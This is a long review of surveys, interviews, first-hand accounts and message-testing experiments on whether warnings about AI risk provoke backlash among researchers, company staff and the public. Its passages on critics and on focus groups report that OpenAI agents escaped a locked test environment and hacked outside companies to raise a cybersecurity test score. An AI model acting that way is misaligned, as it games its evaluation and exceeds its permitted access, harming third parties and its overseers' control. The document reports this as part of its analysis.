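| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

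Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, then stayed at about 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance would very rarely produce so large a rise. The question asks whether safety research should have *more* priority than it does at present, so if the field was growing, steady support would mean that the amount of safety research researchers wanted was rising too.

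Researchers can want society to do more about AI safety without wanting to do the work themselves. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted. While 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

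### The fall in 2023

The best evidence for backlash in these surveys is that respondents' average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share who put the chance at 10% or more also fell, from 48% to 38%. Between the two surveys, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, and many well-known researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Researchers might have been reacting against these warnings.

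However, concern did not fall on every measure. AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The average answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% in both years. Given the sample sizes, the true change in the average was probably between a fall of about three points and a rise of about four, so a five-point fall is unlikely.

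On a version of the question about losing control of AI, the averages were 20.5% and 19.4%, also nearly unchanged. On the question where the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell, respondents also gave less weight to extremely good outcomes. They may have come to expect a less dramatic future in general without rejecting the case for danger.

The wider range of venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain the fall, because respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to the full sample's. The kinds of people who chose to reply may still have differed between the two years. The surveys did not follow the same individuals, so they can't show whether anyone who was worried in 2022 changed their mind.

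Adding the 2019 survey to the series would create another apparent dip in concern, but the dip may reflect only a change in wording. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers that year, who gave a median 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the 2019 team had reworded or altered many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI.

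AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, after another year of public argument about AI risk. Its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but its blog still listed none in January 2026, so the published results end with the 2023 survey.

### Who answers surveys about AI risk

A survey could miss backlash if the people who were put off refused to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by paying respondents $50 and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit at the questions about extinction. The median risk estimate was also 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject, so the result is unlikely to have come from a group who were already strongly concerned.

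In 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, sent invitations with different logos, including that of Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If researchers strongly disliked such organisations, we would expect them to ignore those invitations more often. Before reminders, each version had a response rate of about 8% to 9%. Grace stresses that this was not a careful experiment, and a busy researcher might not notice a logo. Still, it is one of the few comparisons that could have revealed messenger derogation among researchers who had not volunteered for anything.

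A few people seem to decline these surveys because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied. Two of them mentioned unwelcome consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to show how common such objections are.

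### Separating outreach from progress in AI

Even a perfectly representative survey could not show what outreach achieved, because AI improved at the same time. Nobody knows how far support for safety research would have risen without outreach.

Support for safety research rose most between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date of human-level AI became only one year earlier. It hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date became 13 years earlier. This counts against the idea that researchers support safety work simply because they think human-level AI is close. But they might also have responded to visible failures, such as biased or unreliable systems, and the definition of safety research was broad enough to include work on these.

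A national or worldwide average can also hide backlash in a small group. Given how many people answered in 2022 and 2023, the margin of error on the change in support was about six percentage points either way. If outreach during that year had turned 5% of the profession against safety research, the comparison could easily have missed it.

### What researchers think others misunderstand

AI Impacts also asked researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research. This comes close to measuring messenger derogation, because the question is about the people who worry as well as the risk itself. The share who answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, so researchers did not become noticeably more dismissive in the year that warnings about AI became front-page news.

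Grace (2017) pointed out a serious weakness in the question when discussing the first survey's results. "People's concerns" could mean a professor's technical argument or a newspaper story about killer robots. A researcher might think films had misled most of the public and still respect Stuart Russell.

The first survey also asked what the most important misunderstandings were, and 74 people answered. Grace grouped the replies and thought the three most common categories expressed much the same view. In her summary, impressive demonstrations covered a large share of what AI could do at the time, AI often failed when a task changed slightly, and nobody knew how to make it general. Outsiders who saw only the successes would therefore think human-level AI was much closer than it was.

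Grace concluded that she had probably been too quick to expect general AI. She also suspected that many researchers took it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades away, so they wrongly assumed that anyone who was worried expected dangerous AI soon. A worried person might instead think that the danger is distant but that preparing for it will take a long time. If Grace was right, a speaker would have avoided some unnecessary arguments by saying plainly when she expected the danger and why she wanted to start early.

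The replies date from 2016, when AI systems were far narrower than today's. A researcher could hardly make the same complaint about models that complete a week's programming work, but might still doubt that they will ever have goals of their own.

### Researchers and the public

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers for the probability of extinction. It argues that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. It also notes that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

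In their own survey, from June and July 2024, researchers answered an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. Only about 3% of answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 5% for hype. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, and 1% mentioned the disempowerment of humans, so even with these related worries included, the total is only about 8%.

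This is consistent with the AI Impacts results. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and a near certainty that it will spread false information, and name misinformation as their main worry. When AI Impacts asked researchers to rate a list of dangers, misinformation also came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys suggest that many researchers take existential risk seriously without making it their priority. A speaker who assumes that researchers have never considered existential risk, or that they worry about nothing else, will misjudge much of the audience.

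O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with surveys of the British public. Among researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is approximate because the researchers came from 92 countries, while the public surveys covered only Britain.

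About half of the researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Outreach that persuaded people only that AGI was coming might therefore attract some of them to building it. But this is another correlation, and enthusiasts may be more inclined to believe that their work will succeed.

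The survey team reported a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to about 4% of the 99,516 invitations. AI Impacts has criticised the low rate and the lack of reported efforts to measure who did not respond. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether worry about existential risk had become more or less common.

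### Companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about a more specific scenario, an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until the process no longer needs people. Seven participants worked at *frontier companies*, which build the most capable models, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics.

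All the participants at frontier companies said they regularly discussed such scenarios at work and that their employers encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical of the idea and more often said they had given it little thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics avoided the subject partly for fear of losing funding.

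Outreach may not have created what seems to be a community norm against raising the subject. The academics attributed their scepticism to decades of broken promises about AI and to a culture that rewards criticism. Participants also pointed out that strong believers often leave universities for frontier companies. Their departure makes the departments more sceptical even if nobody changes their mind. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors.

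Researchers can also be comfortable with the scenario without being worried enough to act on it. The company researchers were helping to build the systems that might bring the scenario about. Some may have found the idea exciting, and an employer that encourages discussion of a danger may still want its staff to work faster.

The interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for measuring how far apart the two groups are. The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25. It found 10 of them through personal recommendations and contacts from a safety research programme, and another seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so participants had probably thought about the scenario more than most of their colleagues.

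Larger surveys show no simple divide between industry and universities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among both industry and university researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worried too much about AI. But "industry" in these surveys includes thousands of ordinary companies, whose staff may have little in common with people at OpenAI or Anthropic. A speaker who is well received at a frontier company might be received much less well at a firm that uses AI to sort invoices.

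## First-hand reports from labs and university departments

Surveys show what researchers think, but seldom how they reacted to a conversation about AI safety. Some people who did outreach have described how listeners reacted, and some listeners have explained what annoyed them. These writers volunteered their accounts, mostly on forums sympathetic to AI safety, so the accounts can't show how common a reaction is. They are better evidence of what researchers object to and whether a different speaker could have avoided the objection.

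### Conversations at universities

Most of the academics Hobbhahn met were more open than he had expected. They agreed there was a problem, asked questions, and often wanted to know how they could help. But they took him less seriously when he opened with extinction. Some seemed to think he wanted attention. Others suspected *Pascal's mugging*, the trick of using a tiny chance of an enormous loss to pressure someone into acting.

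He found his listeners' scepticism about extinction from AI understandable. He is sceptical too when people tell him that nuclear power stations or fertiliser will wipe out civilisation, because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen, and they had the same difficulty with AI. He eventually stopped mentioning extinction unless someone asked.

Most listeners thought that deliberate misuse, such as a government using AI for surveillance, was a much bigger problem than an AI with the wrong goal. After some discussion, they usually conceded that the wrong-goal idea was less crazy than it had sounded. Others assumed that AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, a misunderstanding he could usually clear up quickly.

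He also stopped trying to convince people. Early on he wanted them to agree that AI safety mattered a great deal and to consider working on it, so most conversations felt like failures and he was less willing to hear criticism. Later he only tried to explain why some people were worried. He wrote that someone who works hard to convince you can feel like a Jehovah's Witness or a seller of fake Gucci bags. Reactance theory would predict that the later approach works better, though he had also had more practice by then.

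Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how models work, told Transformer that academics had felt the suspicion you have "about someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Hobbhahn knows of people who entered AI safety because of their conversations with him, although most of the people he talked to changed nothing about their work. One commenter on his report, who had discussed the subject with 30 to 50 academic staff over six years, reported nearly the same experience. The commenter added that academics' politics affected which arguments appealed to them. Left-leaning academics often responded to arguments about bias and unemployment, and libertarians to arguments about censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were often surprisingly receptive to the argument about extinction, so leaving out that argument may not suit every audience.

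Soares thinks the speaker's embarrassment is more of a problem than the subject. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he adds that speakers can talk with authority because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern. A doctoral student in Tübingen in 2022 could cite fewer such people. Both men could be right about the audiences they know, but neither has compared a confident talk about extinction with a confident talk that leaves it out.

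### Rejecting the argument at first sight

David Krueger, who later worked with Field on the 2025 interviews, estimated that as a graduate student he spent between 100 and 400 hours discussing existential risk with machine-learning researchers. He thought many rejected the idea outright because it conflicted with rules of thumb that usually serve researchers well. One such rule would be to distrust people who predict the end of the world. They put the chance of an AI takeover at what he called "0+epsilon", meaning above zero but too small to think about.

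He also suspected that researchers didn't realise how many of their colleagues were worried. He was less sure of this, because people don't like to be seen basing their opinions on other people's.

Krueger's remedy was to argue only that advanced AI raises the chance of human extinction by a non-trivial amount, such as 1%, and that researchers could usefully work on reducing that risk. He stressed that the future was unpredictable and hardly mentioned his own estimate of the risk, and he reported good results. When he co-hosted a session to present this case, about 30 people expressed interest but only three came, so he learned little about how well it worked.

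One reader of his outline replied that researchers usually get stuck on the first claim, that AI makes extinction more likely at all. Another thought the outline lacked a plausible, concrete scenario. If they were right, a speaker has to explain step by step how the danger would arise, as well as keep a modest tone.

Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, has also described how academics judge the field by what they read online. According to Transformer, he wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, led some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where beginners are most confident and know least. Messenger derogation can therefore begin before a speaker arrives, because a department may have formed its opinion years ago from somebody else's blog post.

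### Lunch at a company lab

In June 2022 an anonymous writer described trying to discuss large-scale risks with colleagues early in their career, at an AI lab in one of the biggest technology companies. Mentioning AGI safety was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues reacted in three ways, none of which required them to consider whether the argument was true. They found the subject *distracting*, because it was a deep question and they had other work to do. They found it *rude*, because it implied that work they all cared about was harmful in ways they had never considered their responsibility. They also found it *low in status*, because they associated it with LessWrong, and LessWrong with anti-progressive politics and indifference to people who were already suffering.

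The writer concluded that good arguments do little to move most engineers and scientists, who think about ethics at work mainly when their colleagues reward them for it or punish them for neglecting it. The writer's example was an open letter, published the day before, in which prominent AI researchers condemned Yannic Kilcher. He had trained a language model on more than three million threads from a hateful message board and used it to post over 30,000 messages. The writer thought researchers supported the letter because the people around them already cared about hate speech, and argued that outreach should therefore try to give alignment the same standing in the profession as fairness. Arguments would matter later, once researchers had accepted the responsibility and were deciding how to meet it.

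Some people who replied objected to the remedy. One feared that allying with progressive causes would not help AI safety, because those causes would take up the attention. As an example, this person cited the risks section that OpenAI had published for its image generator DALL·E 2, which focused on stereotypes.

The diagnosis has problems too. The writer says the group was not building anything much like AGI, so colleagues had some reason to find the subject irrelevant. Other people in the same discussion rejected the arguments on their merits. An engineer in high-frequency trading, where software already acts on its own, was unconvinced by the case for catastrophe and optimistic about keeping AI safe by restricting what it could do. Another reader, who had worked through most of the introductory material recommended in the discussion, complained that much of it was old, long and full of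 gaps.

Gates's interviews from earlier that year suggest that researchers are influenced by their colleagues' approval as well as by argument. Many agreed with the alignment argument in private, but few later reported doing anything new at work, perhaps partly because they feared their colleagues' disapproval.

### What the critics object to

Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie are researchers affiliated with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In July 2023 they and a Google researcher published the Noema essay that called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They were responding to open letters that year from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. In September the three explained their objections to someone from the AI safety community.

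They objected to respected scientists calling existential risk a global priority, but not to research on it or even funding for that research. Richards said that politicians remember only a few points from any conversation, so a warning about extinction may displace one about present harms, such as the bias that makes current models unfit for mortgage decisions. Sridhar added that experts disagreed about whether a pause would even make AI safer.

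Some of their complaints were about how advocates argue. When Lajoie explained why he doubted that AI would cause extinction, people typically replied by raising other serious harms, as though he had denied those too. Sridhar had seen advocates start by describing an AI pursuing its own goals and then switch to a human organisation using AI. Richards disliked probabilities that seemed to have no basis. He compared them to a poll of palaeontologists on the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur, which would produce an official-looking number even though nobody knew the answer.

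An AGI researcher was blunter in an older online discussion about how to reach people in the field, writing "please don't waste my valuable time and the time of my colleagues". The researcher accepted that AI would misbehave, since all software has bugs, but thought people could handle the failures. If a delivery van kept turning right until it ran out of fuel, someone could send a tow truck, and insurance, liability law, regulation and testing already dealt with worse failures. An AI that hacked into military computers and started a nuclear war would be more serious, but the researcher considered that a film plot. In the researcher's view, the arguments for it relied on idealised models with infinite computing power and ignored the systems that AGI researchers were building. The researcher also resented safety advocates for dominating discussions and recruiting talented people who might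 otherwise have worked on AGI.

A better speaker could deal with some of these objections, but others would need better evidence.

| Objection | Manner or substance | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates switch between rogue AI and human misuse | Manner | Describing one scenario at the start and keeping to it |
| They treat doubts about extinction as a denial of all harm | Manner | Asking which risks the listener does accept |
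| They attach precise numbers to guesses | Both | Admitting how little supports the number |
| They make today's models sound more capable than they are | Both | Describing what current models get wrong |
| Extinction should not be a global priority | Substance | Stronger evidence of the danger, and a remedy that experts agree on |
| Nobody has demonstrated the danger | Substance | Repeatable experiments |
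| Outreach wastes researchers' time | Depends on whether the risk is real | Evidence first, then shorter and rarer requests |

It can be hard to tell the two kinds of objection apart. Richards said he would have supported a statement that extinction from AI was something researchers needed to consider. That statement makes a weaker claim, so the organisers could have won his support only by leaving out the point he disputed, even though his objection sounds like a complaint about wording.

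Richards thought AI research in 2023 resembled climate science in the 1970s, when the data was still unclear. If it came to resemble climate science around 2000, he said, he would make AI safety a priority.

The AGI researcher demanded a demonstration. An opponent in the same discussion imagined a program that could reason about code, find security holes in important systems and take control of them, but admitted that nobody had built one. Systems with some of these abilities have since appeared. In April 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model had found flaws in widely used software that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score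 on a cybersecurity test. The OpenAI incident is a real case of a capable system pursuing a score in ways its developers never intended, though it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone.

### Should company safety researchers speak publicly?

Most of these accounts concern outsiders, students or junior staff. Safety researchers at AI companies, by contrast, see their audience every day. Some accept these jobs partly because they hope that colleagues who build AI will take the danger more seriously if they regularly eat lunch with someone who is worried about it.

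Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argued that many safety researchers at AI companies would prefer a worldwide ban on building AGI, at least for now, and should say so publicly. In their view, politicians will not negotiate a ban if they think the experts are comfortable with the race to build AGI, and a researcher could support a rule that would bind every company while still working as hard as anyone for their employer.

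Buteau put this position to several friends at AI companies and recounted the conversations as a single anonymised dialogue. The friend in the dialogue agreed that the position was logically loyal to the company, but said "the vibes are all wrong". The friend expected to lose face and get a bad reaction from colleagues, and thought the company might even fire them.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the proposal and didn't think a ban was politically realistic. He expected a public statement to either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company and reduce his influence. He also thought senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers", and was sure this had already happened to some extent after the upheavals at OpenAI. He thought an internal memo, or alarming examples of AI behaviour shared in popular chat channels,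 would do more to change colleagues' minds.

Soares replied that silence misleads the public, because listeners who hear alignment researchers sound cheerful on podcasts will assume that scientists have the problem under control. He thought that even 12 respected people at one company could make their colleagues feel able to say more. Nanda would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees had publicly asked the world to shut down their own companies and everyone else's.

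Staff disagreed about how risky it is to speak candidly. Someone who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable regularly told colleagues that the world's approach to AI was reckless, and had not suffered socially for it, but did not expect the same at other companies. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, although in hindsight the fear often had no concrete basis.

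Silence can keep this kind of fear going. Suppose Mira and nine teammates are all privately worried, and each waits for someone else to speak. Each sees nine colleagues who seem calm and concludes that no one else is worried. If one of them spoke up without being harmed, that could correct the mistake, but getting into trouble for it would confirm the fear.

Two participants described other risks of speaking out. One researcher had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but now thought it somewhat premature, because early alarms could use up support that a later pause would need. The other feared that once speaking out became normal, colleagues would press one another to make statements more extreme than their real views.

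### When staff did speak

Within a year, many more staff were speaking publicly. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. By an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, the signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

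Nanda's signing the letter doesn't show that he had been wrong about the 50. The letter asks governments to prepare for a possible slowdown, a much smaller request than a ban. Signing was also fairly safe, since Anthropic's chief executive signed too, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

Soares thought the letter played down the danger. He pointed out that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either the recent hacking or the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. The letter's organisers accepted a weaker message to get more signatures.

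In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, describes his colleagues' reactions in a group chat. One wrote that he had said what they had all been saying. Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public", and called that a good thing. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and an employee of Google DeepMind then voiced their fears under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade.

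The campaigner Connor Leahy told the reporters that people had kept quiet for a very long time because they feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". If he is right, the warm response from Coxon's colleagues suggests that this fear of backlash was partly mistaken by 2026. The article doesn't describe how colleagues who disagreed with Coxon reacted.

Outreach may have had little to do with the change. Coxon said that incidents such as OpenAI's hacking had increased his concern, and described his decision as mostly gradual and emotional. Senior scientists had also made the subject respectable. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that by November many employees of Anthropic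 and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models.

Speaking out is also less risky for a scientist whom every competitor wants to hire than for a new engineer. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) attributes the influence of outspoken researchers to their scarcity, which has pushed pay for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The podcaster Rob Wiblin makes a similar argument in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, urging staff to object loudly, partly because companies are scared of losing the people they need.

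On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi presents as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent has limits. A source close to the US administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, the kind of reaction Nanda had feared from executives.

### Why the accounts may mislead

Hobbhahn and Krueger wrote from memory and gave only rough totals. Neither published a tally of how listeners reacted, so one scornful professor could have left a stronger impression than ten polite students. Speakers also see only part of the reaction. A doctoral student who finds the subject ridiculous can nod at a poster and joke about it later over lunch. Only the anonymous company writer describes conversations of that kind.

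People who had good experiences may be more likely to write about them. Suppose 100 people try outreach and half are discouraged by it. If 12 of the encouraged people and 4 of the discouraged ones publish their experiences, readers will find three success stories for every failure. Hobbhahn now runs Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, so his conversations did not discourage him.

Company staff have had other reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, described an agreement that forbade former OpenAI employees from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign it could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. A former employee told Transformer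 that the company's review process discouraged people from starting projects that it might block. These pressures would make staff look calmer than they were, though journalists looking for a rebellion could create the opposite impression.

Older accounts may also be out of date. Academics once treated alignment as a fringe subject, but Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

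Findings that recur in accounts from people with very different opinions deserve more trust. Both Hobbhahn and the AGI researcher say that researchers want a concrete mechanism or an experiment, and participants in the Gates and Burns pilot had similar preferences. People who did outreach and people who received it both say that researchers dislike being recruited. From Krueger's graduate years to the 2025 debate, people also thought that researchers' willingness to take the subject seriously depended on what they believed their colleagues thought. The accounts conflict on whether to mention extinction, and the answer may have changed since 2022.

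None of the writers describes a researcher who was open to the argument and then turned against it after a conversation. The Noema essay comes closest to backlash, since the 2023 letters provoked four researchers into arguing publicly against them. But those four may already have been just as sceptical and had no reason to say so until the letters appeared.

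## Experiments on the public with risk messages and messengers

Most studies of how AI researchers respond to outreach are too small to detect modest effects, and few have comparison groups. Experiments on the public do better on both counts, because experimenters can pay thousands of people to take part and randomly assign what each person reads. Many in the Harvard audience presumably signed up because AI risk interested them, but participants in these experiments sign up for other reasons. However, most of these participants know little about AI and have no professional stake in it.

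### Headlines about extinction

Richards and other critics fear that warnings of extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants each read five news headlines with the opening lines of the stories. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the topic would differ between groups but the style and political slant would not.

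On average, the extinction headlines made people take the danger more seriously, the opposite of belief backfire. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third.

The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

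| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed significance. When they asked the same question again in their third and largest experiment, the rating rose slightly. The published *p*-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely but a small one is still possible.

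However, these experiments don't refute Richards's objection, which was about politicians. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a politician with one hour to spend on AI has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

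### Why extinction can still be the weakest theme

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random from a set of 18, and the person had to choose the most and the least compelling. The set included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

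Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and their best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one must come last even if they all work. Suppose four messages would raise a reader's willingness to sign a petition by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. She would pick the first as the least compelling, and she would do the same if it had lowered her willingness by 20 points. The ranking can't distinguish a weak positive effect from backlash, and Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group with which to do so.

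Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, people chose mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher too.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Their survey tested none of these. If the first were right, people would dismiss warnings of extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants found extinction more credible after reading about it. Tannenbaum and colleagues had also found no support for a related prediction in their review of fear appeals.

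The two studies are compatible because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believed about AI, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would move them to act. A parent might believe that AI could end humanity and still be more willing to call a politician about the chatbot on her son's phone. This is consistent with search data reported by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and rose only in August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. The public seems to have ignored the earlier warning rather than turned against it.

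Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create public demand for laws that would reduce AI's risks in general. Their advice makes sense for a campaign that needs votes, because a law can limit dangerous AI even if its supporters were thinking about unemployment. It is less useful for outreach to researchers, who can't help solve the problem of controlling advanced AI unless someone explains it to them. A speaker who talked only about jobs would leave that explanation out.

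### Company leaders and a real incident

In July and August 2026, the commercial message-testing firm Engagious ran two rounds of online focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were *dial tests*, in which participants register their reactions moment to moment as they follow a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or give the number of participants.

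The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of OpenAI's July hacking incident, which it reports had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

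Engagious concluded that a catastrophe needs a real example to seem plausible. That may be right, but when the firm added the real incident, it also removed the speakers, whom conservatives distrusted. Either change, or both, might explain why the second script did better. Engagious also added an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.

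Testing four versions of the script would have separated the effects of the two main changes: the leaders' warnings alone, the incident alone, both together, and neither. If the incident had worked equally well with and without the leaders' warnings, that would have suggested that naming the leaders did little harm.

The speakers may have mattered. Company leaders profit when investors believe their products are powerful. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling describes their warnings as partly fundraising and partly ego, though a consultant quoted in the same article says some executives attribute the warnings to genuine concern. Amodei, quoted in Willison (2026), attributes the public's negative view of AI mainly to decades of distrust in companies, governments and the technology industry, not to his warnings. He has an interest in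 that explanation, but even if it is correct, listeners who already distrust the industry may discount what its leaders say about danger.

People can also accept a warning from someone they don't trust. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), conducted in May, Musk's warnings made an impression on many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Advocates of those policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

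### Trust in AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists, though scientists might be more credible messengers than executives. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from national surveys of 1,500 to 1,750 adults. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable. The last row shows how much more favourable liberals were than conservatives across all 13 questions.

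| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

The public apparently doubts AI scientists' values more than their ability. AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences, which are also what people who warn about AI worry about. Some respondents may have given low scores because they had heard such warnings and believed them, so a low rating of "AI scientists" doesn't show that the public would distrust an AI scientist who warned of danger. Walter and colleagues did not ask about those scientists separately, and the surveys can't show what caused the distrust because they were not experiments.

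The small gap between liberals and conservatives helps anyone hoping to warn both, but it may not last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) found that in February and March 2026, majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. In September, President Trump called concern about AI a hoax by the "Radical Left" and compared it to global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026). If his supporters adopt that view, attitudes to AI scientists could come to resemble attitudes to climate scientists, which are much more divided.

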